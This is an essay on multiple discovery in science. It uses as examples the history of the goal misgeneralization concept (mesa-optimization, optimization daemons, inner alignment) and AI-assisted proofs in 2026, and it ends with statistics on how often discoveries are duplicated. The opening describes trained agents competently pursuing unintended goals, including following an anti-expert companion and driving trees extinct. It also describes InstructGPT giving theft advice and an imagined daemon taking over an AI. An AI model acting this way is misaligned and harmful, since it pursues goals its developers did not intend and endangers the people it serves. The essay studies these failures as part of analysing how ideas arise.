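Some of Shah and colleagues' examples answer the objection better. In one grid game, an agent gets a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn nothing. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having, then let it play for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. The training data contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agent had earned points for apples but never for shields. An agent trained on 100-step games, which sometimes continued after the monsters were gone, learned the intended goal.

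In another grid game, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase, and the agent's own growing skill causes the distribution shift. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it chops so poorly that getting better always increases its reward. Once it chops well, it destroys nearly every tree and then earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to chop less. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

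The third example doesn't use reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, 10 example dialogues in which a computer prompts for the values of two unknown letters in an expression and then evaluates it. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It behaved as though every dialogue had to include at least one question.

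In the most striking case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had an expert companion that knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this companion too and was penalised repeatedly, though it could observe its rewards and so could in principle have noticed the penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. If it had got stuck, as it did when its view was upside down, it would have lost little reward.

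DeepMind (2022) noted when announcing the paper that nobody had designed this example. It came from the company's earlier work on how agents learn from each other, and Ed Hughes, who had worked on that project, brought it to the team's attention.

A fifth example may not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to "be informative" because its training contained few harmful questions. But during training, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed. Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

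### Where the idea came from

Neither group invented the concept, which dates from well before 2021. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. Dai asked why people are not "faithful servants of our genes". Evolution gave humans desires that used to lead to having children, but then humans invented birth control. Dai thought that a superintelligent AI would find it just as easy to get round any desires its makers built in.

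In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, Dai recalls that the 2003 message went mostly unnoticed and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016. Dai had forgotten the message too, and thought the idea was new after hearing people discuss it at a MIRI workshop.

That is the closest thing in this history to an independent rediscovery, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, Dai's argument depended on memes, meaning ideas that spread from person to person and evolve faster than genes can respond. One suggested remedy was to build only one superintelligence, so that it would have no one to exchange memes with. Someone who followed that advice would worry about what AI systems say to each other, and would have no particular reason to move a coin. Second, Dai thinks that Eliezer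 Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, probably influenced the message, and Yudkowsky also wrote the 2016 version.

That version is Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, from March 2016. Yudkowsky argued that if a process optimizes a system hard enough, the system can become an optimizer itself, with its own goals. Natural selection did this when it produced human brains, whose goals at first correlated with reproduction but later did not. Yudkowsky called such an optimizer a daemon, and imagined one taking over an AI in pursuit of something that had once correlated with the amount of available memory. Also in 2016, Paul Christiano described a related danger in an idealized prediction method that draws on every computer program consistent with the data. Some of those programs might contain intelligent beings with their own goals, who could use the predictions to influence the world.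 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts on daemons in early 2017.

Meanwhile, researchers at DeepMind were drawing a similar distinction in other terms. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues separated three objectives: what the designers wish for, what they build into the system, and what the system's behaviour reveals. Goal misgeneralization is one kind of gap between the last two. The same year, Jan Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" between what a model was optimized for and what it appears to be optimizing. Neither description distinguishes a system that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has broken down.

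In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which became the standard reference. They coined "mesa-optimization" for what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, and "inner alignment" for the problem of giving that model the intended goal. Soon afterwards one of the co-authors, Vladimir Mikulik, wrote a post called "2-D Robustness", in which he distinguished a model that loses its capabilities in a new situation from one that keeps them but pursues a different objective. In 2020 Hubinger called the second a failure of objective robustness.

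By then the concept was essentially complete. It still lacked an experiment, although people had already proposed some in writing. Koch and colleagues call *Risks from Learned Optimization* their main inspiration and claim priority only for the first demonstrations. So if anything was discovered twice in 2021 and 2022, it was how to demonstrate the failure and define it precisely.

### Who knew whom

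The field was small, and the same few people turn up at several points.

| Person | Earlier work | Connection to the two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019); "objective robustness" (2020) | Advised Koch and Langosco's team |
| Vladimir Mikulik | *Risks from Learned Optimization*; "2-D Robustness" (2019) | Had written a 2020 article with four of the DeepMind authors |
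| David Krueger | The 2018 paper on the reward-result gap | Co-author of the ICML version |
| Rohin Shah | A 2021 talk on generalization, which the ICML version cites | Advised Koch and Langosco's team; first author of the DeepMind paper |

Mikulik and Leike both helped to write the 2020 article on specification gaming (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues). The DeepMind team therefore had recent links to *Risks from Learned Optimization* and to the company's own 2018 work.

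Shah is the most important connection between the two groups. In the May 2021 preprint, Koch and colleagues thank Shah and Hubinger for "guidance and feedback throughout the course of this project". On June 23, Koch and Langosco described the work in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. Shah commented that he was glad someone had finally run the experiments.

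The two groups also influenced each other. The ICML version adopts Shah's term and lists the DeepMind paper in its bibliography as forthcoming, so at least one group knew about the other's unpublished manuscript for some months before ICML. DeepMind published its paper in October 2022, citing the ICML version. The work of Langosco's group was its closest precedent, and Shah's group repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. It found the same failure, and also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere.

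### The case for a multiple, and the case against

There is still a case for calling this a multiple discovery. In the ICML version's contributions note, Langosco and colleagues write that Koch and Langosco "independently proposed" demonstrating the failure. The natural reading is that each had the idea without the other, before AI Safety Camp put them on the same team. If so, this was a multiple discovery that didn't produce the usual evidence, a pair of rival publications, because the two worked together.

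Shah's team also did more than extend someone else's work. Its definition is more general than Langosco and colleagues' and includes a condition that theirs lacks. The companion-following agent came from an unrelated project inside DeepMind, so the team had evidence that did not depend on CoinRun. Shah was thinking about the subject early enough to advise the first group, give a talk in 2021 and supply the name. DeepMind might well have published much the same paper if Koch and Langosco had never met.

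The simultaneous discovery could also be placed earlier. Between 2016 and 2019, people around MIRI thought about evolution and about optimizers inside optimizers, and arrived at a distinction between the goal a system is trained on and the goal it ends up with. DeepMind's researchers arrived at a similar distinction in 2018 by classifying the ways a design can go wrong. The two groups had different starting points and vocabulary, and DeepMind published its terms before *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out.

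The case against independence is stronger. On the scale above, the DeepMind paper has a direct debt to the first one, because its first author advised the earlier project during the work and read the results as soon as they were public. Shah and colleagues cite Langosco and colleagues for existing demonstrations, say that their own work "complements" those by covering new kinds of system, and don't claim to have found the failure independently. The 17 months between the two papers were also plenty of time for the first to influence the second.

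Koch and Langosco's separate proposals are more independent than that, but they proposed an experiment. Both proposals came after *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and two of the games the team eventually built followed suggestions that Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had posted in 2019. When two people read the same list of open problems and pick the same item, their choice shows that the item was attractive, but not that someone else would have written the list.

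In the earlier candidate, the DeepMind and MIRI researchers of 2016 to 2019 belonged to one community, and nobody has documented what they knew of each other's work at the time. The most one can claim is probably that they shared a literature. Their ideas also match less closely, since neither DeepMind text distinguishes competent from incompetent failure, a distinction Mikulik made in 2019.

If dated drafts showed that Shah's team had written down its definition before the spring of 2021, the definition would be a second discovery, though the concept would still have come from the same source.

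### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Groups outside AI safety may be better candidates for independence. In April 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues, most of them in Tübingen, published a paper on what they called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. For instance, a classifier that has only seen cows in Alpine pastures may fail to recognize a cow on a beach because it has learned to rely on grass.

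Seven months later Alexander D'Amour and a large group, mostly at Google, described underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure does not specify which of several seemingly equivalent models it should produce. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only details such as the random numbers that training starts from. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently under conditions closer to real use, for example on medical images from a different type of camera.

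These framings have a lot in common with goal misgeneralization. In Shah and colleagues' account, failures become possible when two settings of a model's parameters do equally well on the training data but behave differently afterwards. This is close to a description of underspecification, and they call goal misgeneralization a special case of underspecification. They also reinterpret some well-known shortcuts as misgeneralized goals. One research group had found that its skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another had deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and the classifier learned to detect snow. Shah and colleagues interpret these systems as having the goals of finding rulers and finding snow.

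The documents suggest much more independence here than between the two goal misgeneralization papers. Shortcut learning and underspecification grew out of problems with image classifiers and medical software, with no obvious influence from work on daemons or mesa-optimizers. The May 2021 preprint cites neither paper. It does cite older work on the same subject, including a 2011 paper by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros on bias in image datasets, and later research on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. The three groups are therefore connected at the level of shared literature.

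But they agree on less. Someone who has read about shortcuts will ask which feature a model relies on, while someone who has read about underspecification will retrain the model and see where the copies disagree. Neither test depends on whether the failing system still acts competently, which is the main point for Koch, Langosco and Shah. A classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf has made one error, but an agent that follows the wrong companion can keep making things worse for as long as it runs, and a more skilled agent is more dangerous.

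Whether these papers count as a multiple depends on which part of the idea is meant. Within 13 months, three groups that had apparently not been in touch described how training can settle on any of several rules that fit the data equally well. That is a better example of an independent multiple than the one people usually give. However, Torralba and Efros had written about biased datasets nine years earlier, and Ng and Russell had described the corresponding problem for reward functions in 2000. The three groups generalized and named a known problem at about the same time, which is less of a coincidence than three separate discoveries of it. The part that matters most for AI risk, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, has only one well-documented line of descent.

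## When researchers share a question or an AI model

Two groups that have no contact can still reach the same idea because they drew on the same source. Koch and Langosco may each have thought of their experiment independently, but both started from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A shared lecture or tool can have the same effect as a shared paper. By 2026 the tool might be an AI model that could do much of the research itself. One case from July 2026 is unusually well documented, because the people involved recorded which model they used, how they used it and what it contributed.

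### Two papers, three hours apart

The problem comes from quantum cryptography. Alice encrypts one bit, a 0 or a 1, in a string of quantum particles (qubits). An attacker who doesn't yet have the key gets hold of the qubits and divides them, in any way physics allows, between two accomplices, Bob and Charlie. Both then learn the key, and each guesses the bit without talking to the other. They win if both are right. They can win half the time by agreeing on a random guess in advance, and in an unclonable encryption scheme they can't do noticeably better than that. No classical code has this property, because anyone can copy a classical message. The scheme needs quantum states because an unknown one can't be copied perfectly.

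Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her student Sébastien Lord introduced the modern version of the problem in 2019. By mid-2026 every known solution was too slow to run, gave the accomplices too large an advantage, or needed extra assumptions.

In July 2026 a speaker at the Simons Institute in Berkeley raised the open question again. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, the listeners included Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA. Spencer's *ai solves 50 year old maths problem* dates OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to July 9.

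Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. This time he gave it to Sol Ultra, which runs several AI agents in parallel, and had it work in two-hour rounds, checking and redirecting it after each one. According to the statement on AI use in Ragavan (2026), *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, the agents settled on a promising scheme, but for the first few rounds they could show only that the accomplices' chance of winning was below some constant greater than one half. Ragavan pushed them towards a simpler kind of argument, and in the sixth round they completed the proof.

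Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They ran the same model inside a "harness", a program that gets a model to propose solutions and criticize them, rather than steering it through a conversation. Their harness drew on one built at UCLA and on a prompt that OpenAI had published with an earlier AI proof. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) credits the model with the construction and the main ideas of the proof.

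On a Thursday in late July, Ragavan sent his proof to his friend Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students. Lin was in a meeting with Ananth at the time and heard there about another proof of the same result. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 that morning, California time, and Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Lin noticed the overlap and put the authors in touch before either paper was public.

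### How close the papers were

The two schemes work in the same way. For each qubit, the key specifies one of three standard measurements (called X, Y and Z) or no measurement. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Alice prepares the qubits so that the product of the results is +1 if the bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Someone with the key can therefore recover the bit by making the specified measurements and multiplying the results.

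Ragavan allows every key except the one that leaves all the qubits alone, which makes 4ⁿ − 1 keys for n qubits. Ananth and Sahai allow half of the 4ⁿ possible lists. If K is the number of keys, both papers' security guarantees come to the same formula:

chance that Bob and Charlie both guess right ≤ ½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / K)

With 10 qubits, the limit is about 51.6% for Ragavan's scheme and 52.2% for Ananth and Sahai's. Ragavan calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical" apart from presentation and one lemma, which the papers prove differently. The two papers match much more closely than any pair of papers on overoptimization or goal misgeneralization.

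The scheme was not entirely new, though. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered having seen it somewhere. Broadbent, Pierre Botteron and several others had published it earlier in 2026, without a proof that it was as secure as researchers wanted. Ananth and Sahai say their construction "is not new". Ragavan calls the earlier scheme very similar, but points out that it used only a small set of keys, in which every pair of measurements conflicts in a particular way. A set like that can't be large enough for the accomplices' advantage to become negligible. The earlier team had confirmed its security formula for sets of up to 17 keys, and 17 keys still leave Bob and Charlie a 62% chance of winning. Ragavan's proof relies on conflicting and compatible pairs being nearly balanced across the full set of keys. It also works for smaller sets, as long as they contain well over 2ⁿ keys. Ragavan's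 paper matches Ananth and Sahai's, yet even with the mathematics written out, they disagree about whether the earlier paper contains the same idea.

Another group was working on the same family of schemes that month. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) proved security against some restricted kinds of attacker and gave numerical evidence for the general case. Botteron had helped devise the earlier scheme, so the Simons talk isn't needed to explain his interest in it.

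### Were they independent?

Ragavan, Ananth and Sahai later merged their papers, and they write in the merged version that the model found the result in "concurrent and independent" conversations with them. That is correct in the sense that matters for credit, since neither side learned the result from the other. But both sides got the question from the same talk and the answer from the same model. According to a table in the merged paper, they used AI to come up with the approach, develop the proof, write the text and check for mistakes, but not to choose the research question. They also steered, checked and rewrote, but most of what the two original papers share came from the work they had handed to Sol Ultra.

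The participants were less surprised than one might expect. Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". He had prepared himself for someone else to reach the same result, because everybody had access to the same model. Ragavan did find the speed "crazy", since the idea was only about two weeks old. Broadbent said the approach was obvious in hindsight, given the many schemes and conjectures already in the literature, and that it felt as if her field had handed over the answer "on a silver platter".

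Her remark adds a third common cause. Besides the question and the model, the researchers shared a published literature that already contained most of the answer.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three months later, two AI systems from rival companies produced a match that is harder to explain away. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is roughly n log log n / √(log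 n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

Anthropic released its own refutation later. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (the word fragments such models write in). The statement describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. A Polish news report, Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, describes the proofs as almost identical and found on the same day. The two algorithms do share at least one notable feature, since both count the solutions as well as detecting whether there are any.

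It is plausible that the two companies worked independently. They compete, each used a model that it had not released, and Anthropic's date is 10 days before OpenAI's announcement. The hypothesis had been famous for decades, so no single talk could have prompted both efforts. But both models had presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature, and both companies were looking for well-known open problems to solve. Experts had not agreed on the answer beforehand. In interviews published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said he was surprised, while Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime sceptic of the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

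### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster objected that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were first. The programmer Simon Willison summarizes Buckmaster's account. The pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. They then heard that OpenAI had picked up a rumour that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". They contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and was eventually told that it was within the past few days. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*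 (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the start of its effort to September 1.

The work could have influenced OpenAI through the rumour or through Codex, an OpenAI product into which Buckmaster had been typing unpublished mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. The similar approach could also have come from published work. OpenAI's proof applies an outside force to the fluid, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces that strategy to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

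Even if OpenAI saw nothing, the rumour makes the timing less of a coincidence. Live Science reported that the AI worked for 88 hours. When a solution takes about four days, its date depends mostly on when someone asks for it, and hearing that a rival has solved something big is a good reason to ask. A rumour could therefore cause two discoveries to happen at the same time even if it contained no mathematics that would make the solutions alike.

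Such disputes can be easier to settle in AI research. Nobody can recover the moment when Wallace first thought of natural selection, but an AI company's servers normally record when someone sent a prompt and what the model wrote back, so Buckmaster's question had an exact answer. Outsiders can use these records only if the company releases them.

### How alike are the ideas that models produce?

A shared model is a strong common cause only if it tends to give different people the same ideas. Two studies are relevant, though neither tests whether separate research groups end up with the same framing.

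For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used these to discard any idea too similar to one they had already kept. This left only about 5%, or roughly 200 per topic. One topic was safety, in the fairly narrow sense of prompting methods that make language models harder to attack or better at protecting privacy.

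If two groups each drew 20 distinct ideas from a model's pool of 200 equally common ones, they would share at least one idea 89% of the time. Real groups would give the model different instructions and background material, which should reduce the overlap, but some ideas are more common than others, which increases it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may repeat ideas less often.

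Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Metaphors are not research ideas, but a framing, like a metaphor, is one of many descriptions that would fit the same thing.

### Common source or new instrument?

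On one reading of these cases, a shared model makes agreement much weaker evidence about the state of a field. If Ragavan and Sahai had put their question to the same colleague and received the same answer, nobody would say that two people had discovered it. On this view, the July papers show what Sol Ultra tends to produce when asked about unclonable encryption. They are weak evidence of what cryptographers were about to find, and results from a hundred more groups using the same model would add little. A later section works out how much this dependence weakens the evidence.

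The other reading starts from the definition of ripeness, which refers to the knowledge, tools and people at hand, and treats a model as one of those tools. Four observers discovered sunspots in 1611, within a few years of the invention of the telescope. Their shared use of telescopes explains why the discovery was ripe then and doesn't make it any less ripe. Similarly, Sol Ultra came out on July 9 and two groups had used it to solve the problem by the end of the month, as one would expect if its release was the condition that had been missing.

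In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a partial result about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how quickly players' chance of winning falls when they must win many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls giving the open part to GPT 5.5, which made little progress. About a month later he received OpenAI's AI-generated proof, which started where his paper had left off. The literature had hardly changed in that month, so the difference in results probably came from the model or from how OpenAI used it.

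But some of these problems may have been solvable for years. Scientific American describes AI systems finding "easy" proofs of supposedly hard conjectures by combining methods that people had already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty keeps people away, so it stays unsolved. In such cases the knowledge existed long before the model, and the model's contribution was to spend hours on a problem that experts had given up on.

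The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different questions. If the question is whether a result will appear soon, the model can count as part of the circumstances, and the July papers are then good evidence that the result was ripe. But the two papers should count as little more than one when judging whether researchers who think differently would all arrive at the result. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are better evidence on that, since they came from different models.

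This kind of ripeness also depends on who has access to the tools. Anyone who could pay for Sol Ultra could have tried the unclonable-encryption problem, and Ragavan got access through a grant. The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis were available only inside two companies. Broadbent worries about "haves and have-nots" in research, and Paturi raises a similar concern about who gets early access.

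The common-source reading is stronger for framings of AI risk than for theorems. If a model is prone to some mistake, everyone who uses it may make the same mistake. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch this, and Ragavan, OpenAI and Anthropic all used one called Lean. Framings have no such checker. Two safety teams could show the same model some puzzling behaviour, receive the same description of it and publish within hours of each other, and the description might still reflect the model's habits more than the behaviour. The teams could test for this by giving the same observations to models from several companies, and to people who had not yet seen any model's answer.

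## How often discoveries are duplicated, and how often by chance

Two safety teams might also publish the same description by coincidence, without the idea being ripe or the teams sharing an AI model. The third step of the argument is that there are more matches than chance would produce, and checking it requires some idea of how often people duplicate each other's discoveries in general.

### Why lists of multiples don't give a rate

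Later lists are much longer than Ogburn and Thomas's. Merton had 264 cases by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434, which took a decade of manual searching, according to Li and colleagues. But the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that multiples are possible.

The lists include only duplicated discoveries, so they can't give a rate of duplication. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton summarizes a different study, for which he tabulated 12,761 major scientific contributions made before 1900. His 1,434 multiples equal 11% of that number, but less than 0.004% of the 41 million journal articles in Li and colleagues' data. Neither comparison is fair, since the periods and the kinds of work don't match, and the lists don't show which percentage is closer to the true rate.

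The law professor Mark Lemley makes a much stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He concludes from surveys of hundreds of important technologies that two or more teams invented almost all of them at about the same time. His conclusion is only as reliable as each survey's method of choosing technologies.

### Attempts to measure the rate

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about being "anticipated", which scientists now call getting scooped. Clancy reports that 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, and that 1.2% had already been scooped on their current project. If the respondents were halfway through those projects on average, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%. That is compatible with the 63% figure, because someone who ran 40 projects with a 2.5% risk each would have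 a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. But the respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same finding, and they couldn't report rivals they had never heard of.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had much better records for *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2020), their study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. When a team has a model that fits its data, it normally submits the model to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. The database therefore shows when two teams were finishing work on closely related proteins without access to each other's results. Clancy reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery between 1999 and 2017.

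This is the closest thing anyone has to a census. It also includes teams that lost the race and would otherwise go unrecorded, since a team's results stay in the database even if it never publishes a paper (Kellogg Insight, 2025). But proteins are unusually well-defined targets. A biologist can list the structures that nobody has solved yet, while nobody could have written a similar list of AI-risk framings in 2015.

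The biologists greatly overestimate their risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 877 of them, who guessed that their chance was 27%, according to the university consortium iSchools. Scientists evidently do worry about rivals, as Merton described.

Deryc Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for duplicated concepts in evolutionary medicine. They compiled the technical words that papers in the field had used up to 2006, then looked for new ones between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 5.6% is too high, because it includes words that the same authors introduced in two of their own papers, and suggests 2–3% is plausible.

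In some ways this is closer to the case of framings than the protein study is, because it usually picks up people who saw that a concept from another field would be useful in their own. But two papers can use the same word for different ideas, and this approach would also miss cases where one idea has two names, such as "objective robustness failure" and "goal misgeneralization".

Michaël Bikard (2020) used citations instead, reasoning that two articles probably report the same finding if later papers keep citing them together in the same brackets. He identified 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is about 0.04%, but most papers could never have qualified, because the method requires several citations and access to the full text of the papers that cite both articles. If one paper in 100 could qualify, the rate would be nearly 4%, and if one in 10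 could, it would be under 0.4%. Because that share is unknown, the pairs are more useful for studying multiples than for estimating how common they are.

The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had filed first. When two applications covered substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to determine who had invented it first. Ina Ganguli and colleagues (2020) compiled all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of 0.02%. He counts every decision as a true duplicate, which errs on the high side, but the count misses inventors who gave up after learning of a rival's patent.

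The highest of these figures is more than 250 times the lowest, mainly because the researchers were counting different things. For scientific papers, 2–3% is a reasonable working figure, although it is based mostly on an old survey and one branch of biology.

### How long an idea would wait

A duplicate that appears within a year or two is different from one that appears much later. If a discoverer had never found an idea, how long would someone else have taken to find it?

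Clancy makes a rough estimate from the same figures. Suppose a researcher drops an idea that would have taken a year to publish, and the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the 2–3% risk applies to a project lasting two years, the yearly risk is about half as large and the range rises to 74–82%.

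| Yearly chance that someone else finds the idea | Chance that nobody has found it after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.8% | 85% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

The 0.8% row is Clancy's estimate for patents. For about 14% of a large sample of American patents, examiners later cited the patent when rejecting someone else's application as not new. At most 57% of these rejections seem to have ended the application, which leaves about 8% of patents reinvented per decade. Clancy doesn't put much weight on this estimate. Some of these applicants may have been copying, and many people who could have reinvented something will have found the patent and stopped.

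Clancy points out the calculation's two main weaknesses. It treats all ideas alike, and it assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, though the chance could rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge or fall as the field moves on to other questions. About 13 years separated Wei Dai's 2003 message from the similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If that was a rediscovery, the wait is unremarkable even at a constant 3% a year, so it can't show whether the chance had been rising.

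### Ideas that look important in advance

Scientists compete much more over some questions than others. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work on it. They report that structures with higher estimates attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster but less well. In their main data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

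Less direct evidence points the same way. Papers on proteins that more than one team solved averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been scooped, even after he allowed for how much they had published.

The rates are much higher for famous inventions. For his essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter researched the histories of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions. He found more than one plausible description or serious attempt for 105 of them (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). He tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanized rubber Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But he generally trusted historians who said inventors had worked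 independently, and many of his classifications were judgment calls.

Importance probably explains only part of the gap between 38% and 3%. Potter set no time limit, so Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor and the transistor Bell Labs built two decades later count as a multiple. Hagstrom counted only rivals who finished during a single project. Historians also search much harder for forgotten rivals of Edison than for rivals of an ordinary inventor.

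Clancy concludes that the main lines of science are fairly robust but the details are not. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, only 12% of such ideas would remain undiscovered after 20 years. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. Potter considers this weak evidence, though, because he didn't separate these ideas from those whose importance was clear beforehand.

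People had already suggested the goal misgeneralization experiment in writing before both Koch and Langosco proposed it. It already looked important, so the duplication isn't surprising. Nobody had asked for the concept itself in 2003. Even if requested experiments were often duplicated, that would not be a reason to expect the same of new concepts.

### Discovery as a lottery

Merton took multiple discoveries as a sign that discoveries are practically inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce about as many. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree at random. Some people reach for the same apple, so some apples are left on the tree. The chance that everyone misses a given apple is (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%.

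The number of people who reach for each apple closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many opportunities but a small chance each time. If μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the probability of exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

Price used μ = 1. The table compares the result with Merton's list.

| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
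|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | can't be observed |
| One | 368 | not included |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

In this model people make 632 of the 1,000 possible discoveries, and 264 of those, or 42%, are multiples. None of them was inevitable, since each had a 37% chance of never being made. So a large share of discoveries can be multiples even if people miss many of the possible ones.

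In 1978 Simonton found that a Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", and that chance undermines the belief in inevitable progress as much as it undermines the theory of the lone genius. A year later he tested three explanations (chance, genius and the spirit of the age) on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age.

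The share of missed discoveries is much less certain than the good fit suggests. Nobody has observed the first two rows of the table, which are the ones of interest. They are extrapolated from the other rows, and they depend on which rows one tries to match. The ratio of triple to double discoveries in Merton's list implies a μ of about 0.85, so people would miss 43% of possible discoveries. Matching the average number of discoverers per multiple requires a μ of 1.4, which lowers that share to 25%.

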